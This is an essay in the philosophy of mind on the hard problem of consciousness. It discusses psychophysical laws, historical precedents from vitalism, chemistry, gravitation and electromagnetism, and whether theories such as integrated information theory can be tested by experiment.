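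A dualist who believes that pain is bad and that physical causes are sufficient could hope for a single law that made an experience more unpleasant the more strongly the underlying brain state drove a creature away from something. This law would explain the whole pattern, leaving her with one coincidence to accept instead of thousands. She still couldn't say why the law didn't make the experience more pleasant instead. Scientific American reports that some philosophers attribute the harmony between experience and behaviour to God. The article considers this an overreaction and proposes instead that some laws of nature work towards goals, one of which might be this harmony. Such laws would make the harmony less surprising, but we would need some other reason to believe in them.

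### Laws as the best summary

Laws may summarize events rather than make them happen. On the "best-system" account that David Lewis developed in the spirit of Hume, the world fundamentally consists of particular events, and the laws belong to the summary of those events that best balances simplicity and informativeness.

Halpin (2026), in *Constructivism for Consciousness*, illustrates the account with the decay of radon. A full record of when every radon atom in the history of the universe decays would leave nothing out, but it would be almost endless. "Some radon atoms decay" is short but gives very little information. The statement that each atom has a one-in-two chance of decaying within four days is nearly as short, and we can use it to estimate how many atoms will be left after any given time. If the best summary of all events includes this statement, then the statement is true. Lewis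 didn't think each atom also had to have a hidden tendency to decay.

The account supports the regularity view when applied to experience. The events include people's experiences along with everything physical, and the psychophysical laws are the parts of the best summary that relate the two. So the laws summarize the entries in the complete list and don't make them true. Someone who asks why a law holds is asking why the events form that pattern, and a Humean will say that there is no further explanation.

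If the list of pairings can't be condensed much, there are no simple psychophysical laws to find. Someone with the list would then know every pairing but have hardly any explanation of them. The best-system account therefore doesn't remove the worry that the laws would be many and complex. It also doesn't explain psychophysical harmony, although the summary might include a principle that pain goes with avoidance because that would make the summary shorter.

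Critics object that the account is circular, because a law can hardly explain why N goes with the taste of chocolate if that pairing is part of what makes the law true. Soleiman replies, following other philosophers, that laws explain their instances scientifically by showing what they have in common. For example, the laws show that the entry for chocolate belongs to the same pattern as the entries for mint and anise, which is useful to know. But anyone who felt that N must somehow bring the taste about will get no explanation of how, because on this account nothing does.

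Soleiman offers this as a defence of Chalmers, who can't easily accept it. In a passage that Halpin (2009) quotes in *Hard Problems, Interpretive Concepts, and Humean Laws*, Chalmers says that a causal connection is more than any regularity between events. He suggests that laws and experience may be the only two things that go beyond the particular physical facts. So the reply to Earp works best for someone like Gamez, who never expected anything deeper than a regularity.

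### Halpin's constructivism

Halpin thinks that Humeans and physicalists have the same problem. We seem able to imagine a "Hume-world" with exactly the same events as ours but no laws. It looks as possible as a zombie world, and if it is possible, laws must be something more than events. A follower of Lewis answers that there is no such world, because a world with the same events has the same best summary and so the same laws. On this view, someone who thinks she is imagining a Hume-world is imagining our own world and leaving out the laws when she describes it.

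Halpin wants to say the same about zombies. For him, the events that need summarising are all physical, whereas a Humean dualist would include experiences among them. Experience comes in only with the summary, as chance does in the case of radon. He relies on a version of the best-system account that allows each science its own best summary, in its own terms and for its own purposes. One of these summaries belongs to everyday psychology, which describes people as seeing, tasting and feeling. On Halpin's view, a person has an experience of red if the ideal version of that psychology implies that she does, and there is no further fact about it.

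To show how this could work, Halpin borrows a theory from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a simplified description of its own attention and that this description helps it control that attention. When a hungry person attends to an apple, her brain combines this description with its models of the apple and of her, and she puts the result into words as "I see the red apple". Graziano and his colleagues found some support for the idea in experiments with disks on a screen. When masking kept people from being aware of the disks, the disks distracted them more, as we might expect if awareness helps people control their attention.

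Halpin claims that talk of experience is part of an indispensable way of interpreting human beings, and that this interpretation starts with the brain's description of its own attention. He doesn't say that an experience of red *is* this description, and he agrees with Levine that any such identity would seem arbitrary. On this view, a zombie is an ordinary person whom we have described only as a mechanism. The view is close to Dennett's account of belief, on which someone believes something if the most predictive interpretation of her behaviour includes that belief.

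If Halpin is right, the taste of chocolate is how the best psychology describes someone whose brain is in state N. No law has to attach the taste to N as a second thing, so the person with the complete list can stop asking why N goes with that taste.

The comparison with chance is hard to accept, though. We believe in the chances of radon atoms because they help us make sense of when the atoms decay. Someone eating chocolate doesn't seem to need a theory to find out that it tastes of something. Halpin mentions this objection, and also the objection that only minds interpret, but he puts both off as comparatively minor, when they look like the main obstacles. To the complaint that his account leaves out what experience is like, he replies that a theory can describe an experience without giving it to the reader, just as a theory of justice needn't make anyone feel the injustice of slavery.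 That is true, but Levine and Chalmers wanted to know why the description applies to a brain in state N at all. Halpin answers that the description is useful, and Chalmers would say that it would be just as useful for predicting what zombies do.

### The same principles under other names

Most physicalists who accept the explanatory gap think experience is more than a useful description. Whether they say that N is the taste of chocolate or only that N makes the taste metaphysically necessary, they need an underived principle to get from N to the taste. Chalmers calls this a primitive bridging principle, and thinks that anyone who relies on one keeps the letter of materialism but gives up much of its spirit.

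This is why he thinks such a physicalist's theory would have the same explanatory structure as his own. The two sides would still disagree about whether a zombie could have existed. Earp's complaint applies to both, unless Papineau is right that identities don't need explaining.

But they needn't leave the same things unexplained. Some physicalists say that N necessitates the taste without being the taste. Pautz calls them emergent physicalists and argues that they face the problem of harmony just as dualists do, because on their view too, a brain state and an experience happen to match. Nagel's complaint is in one way worse for them than for Chalmers. Chalmers thinks the link could have been otherwise, so he doesn't have to explain why it had to hold, whereas emergent physicalists think it had to hold and can't say why. A physicalist who thinks that pain is identical to a brain state avoids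 the problem of harmony, provided she can accept that pain isn't bad by its nature.

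## What earlier gaps in scientific explanation show

Nagel hopes that someone will eventually explain why brain state N goes with the taste of chocolate, partly because scientists have explained so many other strict correlations. Chalmers expects the explanation to end in a basic law, partly because physicists have had to accept basic laws before. Other philosophers think the history of science shows that the puzzle is less special than it looks. Together, these philosophers argue mostly from four cases: life, chemical compounds, gravitation and electromagnetism. In each case, people faced something their best theories seemed unable to explain. Sometimes more data helped, sometimes a new concept did, and sometimes people agreed to use a law without knowing why it held.

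### Life

Vitalists doubted that any physical mechanism could do what living things do, such as grow, reproduce and adapt to their surroundings. Some supposed that a vital spirit did these things. Biochemists then found the mechanisms, so a vital spirit was no longer needed to explain them. The main change was in the data. Biologists formed new concepts but needed no new basic law, and they still meant much the same by "growth" and "reproduction" as the vitalists had.

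Daniel Dennett imagines a vitalist who accepts that biologists have explained all these functions but still insists on a "hard problem" of life itself. We would think this person confused, and Dennett thinks the same of people who insist on the Hard Problem of consciousness. Paul Churchland invents a nineteenth-century philosopher who believes that physicists can't explain light. This philosopher argues that a blind woman could know all about electromagnetic waves and still be ignorant of "luminescence", and that we can conceive of a universe that has the same waves but is completely dark.

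Chalmers doubts that many people ever argued like Dennett's vitalist, and says it is no accident that Dennett had to imagine him. Real vitalists asked how a merely physical system could reproduce or adapt, not why life accompanies reproduction and adaptation. The dark universe makes sense only if we imagine that nobody in it sees anything, so the physics leaves out only the experience of seeing. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) also points out that vitalists proposed the vital spirit to explain something else and could drop it once they had a better explanation, whereas the taste of chocolate is itself one of the things we want to explain.

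Chalmers names only one real vitalist, the philosopher C. D. Broad, though he allows that a few others may have thought that something beyond the functions needed explaining. This hardly matters to his argument, because such a vitalist would have had no reason to believe in the extra thing, whereas someone eating chocolate seems to have an excellent reason to believe in its taste. So the success of biochemistry can't show that the brain's functions are all there is to explain, and Dennett has to argue for that separately. The vitalists were still badly wrong about what mechanisms could do, which supports Patricia Churchland's warning against arguing from ignorance.

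### Chemistry

In 1925 chemists couldn't work out the properties of silver chloride from what they knew about silver and chlorine, so they had to examine samples. They had found many general laws, for example that a certain grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen atoms makes a compound acidic, but only by comparing compounds. In *The Mind and its Place in Nature*, Broad (1925) thought that such laws might be "emergent", meaning that nobody could deduce them, even in principle, from how the ingredients behave separately or in other compounds. He saw nothing unscientific in this, because chemists can make predictions from an emergent law as they can from any other, and they had made a lot of progress without assuming that deeper laws explained theirs.

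Broad imagines a "mathematical archangel" who can see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If the laws of chemistry are emergent, even the archangel has to observe silver chloride to find out how it behaves. If they aren't, he can deduce nearly everything in a textbook entry on ammonia, including that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through them, that the compound contains three hydrogen atoms for every nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas which dissolves readily in water. But he can't deduce its pungent smell. He could predict what ammonia would do to the lining of a person's nose and to her olfactory nerves, but unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself, he couldn't predict that she would smell anything, let alone that particular smell.

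Broad's suggestion about chemical laws did not last long. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond, and chemists can now calculate many properties of compounds that nobody has made. Broad had allowed for this, writing that it is always possible that a law about purely physical behaviour seems emergent only because we know too little about microscopic structure or aren't good enough at mathematics. He thought that smells and colours were different, and quantum mechanics hasn't undermined that part of his view, because an archangel who had mastered it would still have to smell ammonia to know what it smells like.

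Broad's argument for treating smells and colours differently is less secure. We can describe a motion by its direction and speed even if nobody has ever seen it, he says, but nobody could form the concept of sky-blue without having seen something of that colour. So even if we knew that colours go with vibrations, we couldn't predict that vibrations of a certain period would go with sky-blue. This explains why an archangel who has never smelled ammonia can't predict its smell, but not why one who knows the smell couldn't work out that it belongs to ammonia. The person with the complete list is in the second archangel's position, because she has tasted chocolate. To show that she can't derive the taste from N, we need something like the structure-and-dynamics argument.

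In 1927 Bertrand Russell remarked that nobody could at present reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) argues in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that this understated the difficulty, because nobody could ever have reduced them to physics as it then was. Physicists had to change their theory radically before anyone could explain the chemical bond, and the new theory fitted a chemistry that had hardly changed.

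Chemists used laws they couldn't explain long before new concepts in physics explained them. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black advised chemists to accept affinity, the tendency of certain substances to combine, as a first principle that they could no more explain than Newton could explain gravitation. He wanted them to put off explaining it until they knew far more about how it worked. John Dalton later made great progress by studying the quantities in which substances combine and leaving aside why they do.

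The quantum mechanical explanation of chemistry is a strong precedent for people who think we lack the right concept of the physical, although quantum mechanics was needed to explain how compounds behave, not how they smell. It gives less support to people who expect basic laws about brains, because the laws of chemistry had seemed irreducible to able scientists and philosophers but turned out to follow from laws about much simpler things.

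### Gravitation

Seventeenth-century physicists thought of the world as a machine whose parts move by pushing one another, and they expected a theory to explain things in those terms. Galileo held that a theory is intelligible only if we can build a device that reproduces what it describes. Newton's law of gravitation didn't meet this standard, because it described any two bodies as attracting each other even when there is nothing between them.

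Christiaan Huygens called Newton's principle of gravitational attraction an absurdity, and Leibniz complained that Newton was reviving the occult sympathies of medieval science. Newton largely agreed, calling action at a distance "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe in it. He looked for another explanation for the rest of his life, but in the meantime he thought it enough that gravity exists and acts according to his laws. According to the historian Thomas Kuhn, Newton's physics took forty years to replace Descartes's even in British universities.

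Chomsky's *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) gives his fullest account of what happened next. Physicists gradually got used to the law and stopped asking how it could be true. In Chomsky's view, they abandoned the hard problem of their day without solving it. They also gave up hope that the world itself would be intelligible to us, and sought only intelligible theories. This is a lower standard, because someone can understand Newton's theory and use it to explain the tides without being able to conceive how one body could act on another across empty space.

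Chomsky thinks we should treat the mind the same way. Nagel has written that we don't really understand the claim that mental states are states of the brain. Chomsky replies that Newton's contemporaries didn't understand attraction either, and that this was a fact about their minds rather than about matter. He quotes Charles Darwin, who asked why thought should be "more wonderful than gravity". So Chomsky would advise the person with the complete list to look for the best theory of the pairings without expecting it to make them intelligible. He is no more hopeful than McGinn about human understanding, and considers it a truism that some things are beyond us, just as no amount of training will get a rat through a maze based on prime numbers. But he doesn't think this should hold scientists up.

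He also argues that nobody has had a clear notion of the physical since Newton showed that matter doesn't work by contact alone, so we can't say what experience supposedly fails to follow from. But Chalmers can state the explanatory gap in terms of structure and dynamics without saying what matter is, because Newton's law and the stranger theories that came later all describe how bodies are arranged and move.

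Newton couldn't explain attraction, but he could explain the tides and the orbits of the planets with one short law that mentions only masses and distances. That gave physicists a reason to accept the law even though attraction seemed absurd. Nobody has a law connecting brains and experiences that does anything comparable, and people who hold the regularity view would need to find one before they could defend unexplained regularities in the same way.

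Chomsky calls the gap that Newton left "possibly a permanent mystery for humans". SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) objects that Einstein closed it. In general relativity, matter and energy curve the spacetime around them, and the effects spread at the speed of light. The Earth responds to the spacetime where it is, not directly to the distant Sun, so there is no action at a distance. The post concludes that Newton's contemporaries were right to want a mechanism but lacked the concepts to imagine it.

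That somewhat overstates what Einstein did. Nobody could build curved spacetime out of levers and gears, and physicists have no generally accepted explanation of why matter curves spacetime as it does. According to the same post, quantum mechanics soon raised new doubts about the mechanical picture. But Einstein did remove the feature that Newton had found absurd. In this case, then, physicists accepted a law as basic for more than two hundred years, explained it with a new concept, and were left with another law that they couldn't explain.

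The history of gravity can support both diagnoses of the Hard Problem. In 1750 there was still more to understand about gravity, even though Newton's law worked well. Gamez might be making a mistake if he concluded from a very successful law about brain and experience that nothing was left to understand. But anyone who refused to use Newton's law until it made sense would have missed two centuries of astronomy, and would still be waiting if they accepted only a mechanical explanation.

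### Electromagnetism

Chalmers cites Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism as a precedent for accepting experience as basic. Physicists wanted to explain, among other effects, why a magnet moving near a wire makes a current flow.

Nagel draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same theory. He thinks the important step was forming the concept of an electromagnetic field. Until then, physicists knew only that the moving magnet and the current went together. The concept let them see that one had to follow from the other, because of what magnets and currents are. Nagel thinks this concept required a bigger leap than the idea that gases consist of tiny particles, since people were already familiar with wholes and their parts. He also points out that the theory went on to explain far more than the magnets and electrostatic charges that first prompted it, which is a reason to think the field is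 more than a name for the correlations.

Nagel and Chalmers both describe something that happened. Physicists added to their list of basic things, and they also formed a concept that turned puzzling correlations into consequences. The two philosophers disagree about the status of the equations that govern the field. Given those equations, the current has to flow, but Chalmers thinks the equations could have been different. Nagel believes that how a thing acts can follow from what it is, so for him the equations themselves may be necessary. No experiment with magnets would settle which of them is right.

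If Chalmers is right about the equations, Maxwell's theory is a poor model for what Nagel wants, because it replaces many unexplained correlations with a few unexplained laws. Chalmers hopes to do the same for experience. In 1998 Nagel suggested that experience might be irreducible to the physical but necessarily connected with it, as electromagnetic fields are with the behaviour of charged particles. But he added that analogies from within physical science couldn't show how such a connection might hold.

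Chalmers's use of Maxwell also has a weakness, which Earp noted: electromagnetic forces helped physicists explain other things, and experience may not. Chalmers answers that we know experience exists whatever it explains, but this doesn't show that experience is basic. We also knew that life existed, and it wasn't basic. Maxwell's example shows that physicists are sometimes right to add a basic property when their explanations fail. We can't tell from it whether experience is one of these cases or whether a deeper theory will explain it, as happened with the laws of chemistry.

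### Baetu's test of the hard–easy distinction

Chalmers calls it a "tempting induction" to infer from these successes that scientists will explain experience as well. He thinks the induction fails because the earlier problems concerned structures and functions, and the problem of experience does not. Baetu (2023), in *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems*, examines three ways Chalmers distinguishes the two kinds of problem and treats each like a medical test. A good criterion should pick out consciousness without also picking out many things that mechanisms already explain.

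Chalmers sometimes argues that mechanisms explain only functions, and that experience isn't a function. Baetu thinks we don't yet know whether experience has a function. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can guess correctly about objects they say they can't see, which may suggest that vision can work without experience. But in daily life they bump into things on their blind side, and they rarely act on what they have taken in unless an experimenter prompts them. They may need the experience in order to act, or the damage may separately impair both experience and action. Baetu also thinks that something without a function can still have a mechanistic explanation. For example, increased blood flow explains the redness of sunburnt skin, even though the redness is only a side effect and probably has no function.

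At other times Chalmers relies on the question of why experience accompanies the functions, which has no counterpart for genes. Baetu again replies with the example of sunburn. In the 1960s immunologists could explain some of the cellular processes that accompany sunburn, such as protein production, but could still sensibly ask why sunburn accompanied those processes. They later found that the processes help cause the inflammation. A question can therefore stay open for a while and still have an ordinary answer.

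Baetu challenges Chalmers's contrast between first-person and third-person data by comparing how doctors measure pain and sunburn. Patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, and clinicians rate a sunburn by eye on a four-point scale that runs from no redness to violet skin with swelling. In both cases people report how something seems to them. They have to compare their reports to discover that they agree much more about redness than about pain. Baetu concludes that we can't tell in advance which experiences will give us information about objective processes, so we can't use the contrast to predict which phenomena mechanisms will explain.

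Some of these objections depend on Chalmers's wording. He often speaks of structure as well as function, and the redness of the skin, as a physical property, follows from how much blood the skin contains. The immunologists' question remained open only because they didn't yet know the whole mechanism, whereas Chalmers claims that his would remain open even if we knew every physical mechanism involved. And although an experience can give someone information about her skin, explaining the skin need not explain the experience. Baetu accepts this last point in a footnote, saying that an explanation of sunburn doesn't explain how people assess it by its appearance. He regards this as normal, because explaining a phenomenon never explains the methods scientists use to measure it. In most sciences, though, someone else can explain the instrument. Here the instrument includes an experience, which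 Chalmers says nobody can explain in physical terms.

Baetu claims that Chalmers hasn't found a property that shows in advance that mechanisms won't explain consciousness, but he leaves open whether they will. Chalmers can defend a better version of the distinction, but only by relying on the structure-and-dynamics argument, which falls short of a proof. He can therefore say that we have a serious reason to doubt that the induction extends to experience, but he can't dismiss the induction entirely.

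### How far the induction goes

Four cases are a small sample, and philosophers didn't choose them at random. These cases are famous because scientists made progress on them, and we don't know how many other problems have seen no progress. The four cases also had different outcomes. Vitalists mostly needed data, chemists needed new physics, and physicists who worked on gravity and electromagnetism needed both new concepts and laws they could not explain. People at the time usually couldn't tell which of these they needed.

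The cases do suggest that basic laws are more likely to concern simple things than complicated ones. Laws about organisms and compounds followed from laws about simpler things. The laws that physicists accepted as basic concerned quantities like mass and charge, and a deeper law eventually replaced even Newton's. This gives some support to Schaffer's doubts about basic laws for things as complicated as N. But Chalmers doesn't expect such laws to be basic either, and the record doesn't support Nagel's new concept over the simpler psychophysical laws that Chalmers expects to find beneath them.

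It is harder to extend the induction to experience itself, because scientists succeeded partly by setting experience aside, rightly, as they did with the smell of ammonia. Nobody explained an experience in any of the four cases, so they give us little idea of how likely it is that somebody will. They don't make failure likely either. Physicists learned a great deal about gravity by ignoring critics of Newton who were confident that they knew what an intelligible explanation had to look like.

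## Can laws about experience be tested?

Astronomers could check Newton's law against the positions of the planets even though nobody understood why bodies attract each other. To check a law about brains and experience in the same way, researchers would have to find out what someone is experiencing without relying on the law itself. We avoided this difficulty in the example of the complete list by assuming that the list was correct. On the regularity view, the only difficulty is finding and testing the entries, so it matters a great deal whether better methods could ever overcome it.

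### The missing instrument

Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* describes a typical experiment. A square or a diamond flashes on a screen, and a second image quickly follows to make it hard to see. The participant says which shape appeared, and then whether she saw it or guessed. She does this about two thousand times. Researchers can interpret her answers in two ways. They can measure how well she tells squares from diamonds with a statistic called *d′*, and treat a high score as a sign that she was conscious of the shapes. Or they can check whether she knows when she is right. If she is right more often when she says "seen" than when she says "guessed", she was probably conscious of some of the shapes. If she beats chance on the trials she calls guesses, she probably perceived some of them unconsciously.

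The two methods often disagree. People with blindsight do well by the first, because they guess accurately, and badly by the second, because they deny seeing anything. According to Mckilliam's *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025), Ian Phillips thinks these people have poor conscious vision that they are reluctant to acknowledge, while Michel and Hakwan Lau disagree. A third measure would help only if researchers already had reason to think that it detected experience. Michel calls this the problem of coordination in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, and says that it arises for most measurement procedures while scientists are developing them.

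Mckilliam separates this "methodological problem" from the Hard Problem. Even someone who only wants to predict and control experience, and doesn't mind if it still seems mysterious, needs to know when it is present, and nobody has a "consciousness meter" to detect it. So an experiment that could decide between two theories will usually involve a case where people are unsure whether the subject is conscious, and researchers may then reasonably consult their own theories to judge it. Mckilliam expects this to drive them further apart. Even if the next generation agreed, it might be only because they had the same training and went to the same conferences.

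### Two laws that fit the same data

Suppose there are two candidate laws. Under the first, anything that shares information widely enough among its parts has experience, whatever it is made of. Under the second, a thing must also have living neurons connected in feedback loops. The two laws agree about every person who can report their experience, and both give the result of a certain experiment a probability of 0.95. If we start by thinking the laws equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. We update them by multiplying by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.95 divided by 0.95, or 1, so the odds are still 1 to 1 after a thousand such experiments.

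A patient with brain damage might be unable to move or speak. If her brain still shares a lot of information but has lost the feedback loops, she is conscious according to the first law but not the second. Suppose we had a meter that was right nine times out of ten. A reading of "conscious" would have a probability of 0.9 if the first law were true and 0.1 if the second were, so it would shift even odds to 9 to 1 in favor of the first law. The same reading from a second patient like her would make them 81 to 1. We have no such meter, only brain scans and her silence, and the brain damage explains her silence equally well under both laws.

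The same problem arises with an octopus that guards an injured arm, or a machine that says it is in pain. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, the machine's wiring explains its words whether or not it feels anything, so its words are not evidence for one law over the other.

Preferring the simpler law, as Chalmers would, affects only the odds we start with. No experiment of this kind will change the odds for someone who starts at 3 to 1 in favour of the first law, or for someone who thinks biology matters and starts at 1 to 3. Many actual theories do disagree about people who can report their experiences, and ordinary experiments can test those theories. The problem is with the laws that remain once those experiments are finished.

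### Block's harder problem

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Ned Block (2002) uses a case of this kind to present a problem he claims is harder than the Hard Problem. The Hard Problem, he remarks, could puzzle someone who had no idea that other people existed, whereas the harder one is about other minds. His example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. A passage quoted in Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to Block's philosophy describes Data as a "merely superficial functional isomorph of us". Data's mental states cause one another, and cause his behaviour, in the ways that common sense recognises in people, but the underlying mechanisms are quite different.

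Suppose neuroscientists discover that human experience always occurs with a certain oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus. The android Data from Star Trek has no cortex, so he doesn't have the oscillation. Perhaps that means he has no experience, or perhaps the oscillation is only the human way of producing it. Studying more humans doesn't seem to help, because in humans the oscillation occurs together with the functions that Data shares with us. Asking Data doesn't help either, since he would say he was conscious whether or not he was.

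Block thinks this reveals a tension between two beliefs that many philosophers hold. The first is that experience is real, in the sense that we can't define it away in terms of functions. The second, which they hold unless something shows otherwise, is that experience has a scientific nature. If the first belief is true, there may be a fact about whether Data has experience that we can't find out even when we know all about his functions. That is an uncomfortable conclusion if experience has a scientific nature. Philosophers who define experience by its functions can easily answer that Data has it, because he performs those functions. Block recognises that these philosophers may take his argument as a reason to reject the first belief.

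The fading-qualia argument doesn't settle the question. Chalmers's Robot copies a human brain neuron by neuron, but Data shares only its rough organisation, so surgeons couldn't turn a person into Data without changing the finer details.

### Aaronson's pretty-hard problem

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks no scientific theory could solve the Hard Problem, because zombies are conceivable. But he thinks a theory might specify which physical systems are conscious, a task he calls the "Pretty-Hard Problem" in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He admires integrated information theory as an attempt to solve this problem, but thinks the attempt fails.

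The theory assigns each system a number, Φ, and a higher Φ means more consciousness. In the version Aaronson discusses, we first divide the system into two parts, *A* and *B*. We then set *A* at random, hold *B* fixed, and measure in bits how uncertain *B*'s next state becomes. This is the effective information from *A* to *B*, written EI(*A*→*B*). For each division,

Φ(*A*,*B*) = EI(*A*→*B*) + EI(*B*→*A*).

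The system's Φ measures how much its two parts depend on each other when it is divided where that dependence is weakest, after adjusting for the parts' sizes. So Φ is large only if the parts depend strongly on each other however the system is divided in two.

Aaronson then describes a system that takes a list of *n* numbers, each with *p* possible values, and multiplies it by a fixed grid of numbers, so that every number in the new list depends on all the old ones. He calculates that

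Φ = (*n*/2) log₂ *p*,

which is half of all the information the system can hold. If *n* is about a hundred trillion, this is more than any plausible figure for a human brain. Yet the system only does a kind of arithmetic that engineers use in the error-correcting codes on DVDs. It may seem unfair to describe it so abstractly, since in a real machine each component connects to only a few others. But Aaronson points out that other codes spread information just as widely using sparse connections.

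He takes it as obvious that such a machine isn't more conscious than we are. He also says that agreement with common sense is basically the only test we have, because no experiment gives us access to experience. If a theory gets the easy cases wrong, he doesn't see what else it could get right.

This is awkward for integrated information theory, but I don't think it amounts to a refutation.

Tononi already accepts that a thermostat is slightly conscious, so he can also accept that a grid is very conscious. Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, add that a surprising prediction can't count against a theory until we have something to compare it with. Our intuition about the grid is a poor comparison, because we would have it whether or not the grid had experiences. But anyone who sets the intuition aside needs another reason to trust Φ in machines, and experiments on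 people don't provide one.

### Same reports, different insides

In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues try to refute integrated information theory without relying on intuition. Signals in a feedforward network travel only from input to output, while in a recurrent network some of them loop back. Mathematicians have proved that both kinds can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. So for any recurrent network there is a feedforward one that behaves the same way, though it may need many more neurons. According to the theory, the recurrent network has some consciousness and the feedforward one has none.

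Two robots built like this would give the same answers in every experiment. If we trust their reports, one robot supports the theory and the other refutes it. If we instead say that the feedforward robot is unconscious whatever it reports, our only reason is the theory we were supposed to be testing. Doerig and colleagues conclude that this theory, like any other that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure, is either false or unscientific.

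A blog post, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), summarises a reply by defenders of the theory. They think that the argument assumes functionalism and that it is fair to use what we know about a system's insides. We could tell the robots apart by opening them up, as they say, but we would find only different wiring. That would not show whether the wiring matters for experience.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, respond that if integrated information theory is true, experience has no effects, so we can't trust what people say about it, even though the theory's axioms rely on such reports. This doesn't seem to follow. The loops in a person's brain can cause her reports even if a brain without loops could have produced the same ones, just as a hammer can ring a bell even if a stick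 would have made the same sound. It does follow that we can't conclude from the reports alone that the loops were necessary.

Kleiner and Hoel generalise the argument to nearly every theory of consciousness. They describe an experiment in three steps:

1. Researchers collect internal data, such as a brain scan, and the theory yields a *prediction* about what the subject is experiencing.
2. They collect other data, usually a report, and make an *inference* about what the subject is experiencing.
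3. If the inferred experience isn't among the predicted ones, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

A *substitution* replaces one system with another that gives the same report but has different internal data, so that the theory makes an incompatible prediction. For example, someone says she tastes chocolate, and the theory predicts chocolate. We replace her with a system that also says it tastes chocolate, but whose internal state leads the theory to predict mint. Since the reports are the same, we infer chocolate both times, so at least one prediction doesn't match what we infer.

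Kleiner and Hoel call internal data and reports independent if the internal data can vary in any way while the report stays the same. They prove that if the two are independent and the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions, a substitution exists for every possible report. The theory is then already false unless every inference from a report is wrong. A system that could have been in the experiment is enough to refute the theory, even if nobody builds it.

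We might try to avoid this with a theory that implies people experience exactly what they can report. The report then fixes the prediction, so the two always match. Kleiner and Hoel call this strict dependence, and prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify with any data we could imagine. They think this applies to behaviourism, and arguably to some versions of global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it is available to many systems in the brain. But researchers can also test a workspace theory by looking for a particular pattern of brain activity, and then the prediction could differ from the report.

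The proof about independence assumes that researchers draw the same inference from the same report, whatever produced it. A researcher could instead trust people's reports and ignore those of other systems. Kleiner and Hoel object that she would then have to disregard an animal that acted as if it were in pain whenever her theory implied that it wasn't. That would be a mistake, but she could give the animal's behaviour some weight, though less than a person's words. Kleiner and Hoel also think that substitutions are probably possible within human brains, for instance with magnetic stimulation. Perhaps they are, but the proof needs the internal data to vary independently of the reports, and changing a person's brain often changes what she says.

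*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) proves that substitutions don't exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) revives the problem for theories that depend on which program a system runs, because we can always substitute the shortest program that computes the same function. A theory that treats all programs with the same inputs and outputs alike avoids this problem but comes close to strict dependence.

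Kleiner and Hoel show that researchers can't rely on reports alone to test a theory of consciousness when they compare very different systems. Their result leaves room for testable theories in which the report constrains the internal data without fully determining it, though they know of no current theory or method that fits this description.

### How people learned to measure temperature

Kleiner and Hoel think temperature is easier to study than experience. Physicists can measure how fast a gas's molecules are moving and, separately, read a thermometer that responds to the gas's temperature. In an experiment on consciousness, the brain's physical state determines both the brain scan and the subject's report. But the two cases are more alike than they seem, because the molecules also determine what the thermometer reads. If McLaughlin is right that the taste of chocolate is a brain state,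 a report caused by that state is a response to the taste.

People also once had no thermometers. They could only feel how hot things were, and they knew that their sensations were unreliable. Michel describes how they improved on sensation. The first instruments mostly agreed with it in ordinary cases, which gave people some reason to trust them. In other cases, sensation was plainly wrong. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both into lukewarm water, it feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. The water can't be both, and the instrument gives a single reading. Later experimenters compared the instruments with one another. They worried about whether the type of glass mattered, and whether old Languedoc wine worked better than brandy in an alcohol thermometer.

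Michel thinks that researchers can calibrate measures of consciousness in a similar way, starting from the rough principles that people who see something better are more likely to be conscious of it and that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. Both principles have exceptions, but researchers can use each one to find errors in the other. Michel doesn't claim that anyone has completed this calibration.

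Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with the conclusion but finds a weakness in the comparison. In the lukewarm water example, one sensation contradicts another, but people with blindsight consistently say that they see nothing. We need a reason to let a measure overrule the reports that led us to trust it.

Mckilliam uses a different example to show how a measurement can give us reason to doubt a sensation. You put your hand in one bucket and then another, and the second feels much warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Your sensations don't contradict each other, and the buckets might really differ. But thermometers and sensations usually agree, and the best explanation is that both respond to temperature. If you can find nothing wrong with the thermometer, you should conclude that your hand misled you.

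The same reasoning might work for mental images. Some people say they have none. In several studies, imagining a coloured pattern didn't affect which of two competing patterns these people saw first, frightening stories had less effect on their skin, and their pupils didn't respond to imagined brightness. If someone reports vivid images but shows none of the usual effects, and researchers can find no fault in the tests, Mckilliam thinks they could reasonably conclude that she is mistaken about her own experience. The opposite case is harder, because someone who shows all the effects but reports no images may be mistaken or may have unconscious images. Mckilliam thinks further research could decide between these possibilities too.

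This works well if there is one thing to find, as there was with temperature. But experience may be mixed up with several things, such as attention, self-monitoring and the wide sharing of information. Mckilliam's other paper illustrates the danger with Newton's method for solving equations, in which we start with a guess and use the slope of a curve to improve it. The equation *x*² − 4 = 0 has two solutions, 2 and −2. If we start at 1, the method gives 2.5, then 2.05, and soon settles on 2. If we start at −1, it settles on −2. In the same way, researchers who start by trusting reports may settle on self-monitoring, while those who start by trusting performance settle on perceptual processing, even if both groups refine their measures carefully.

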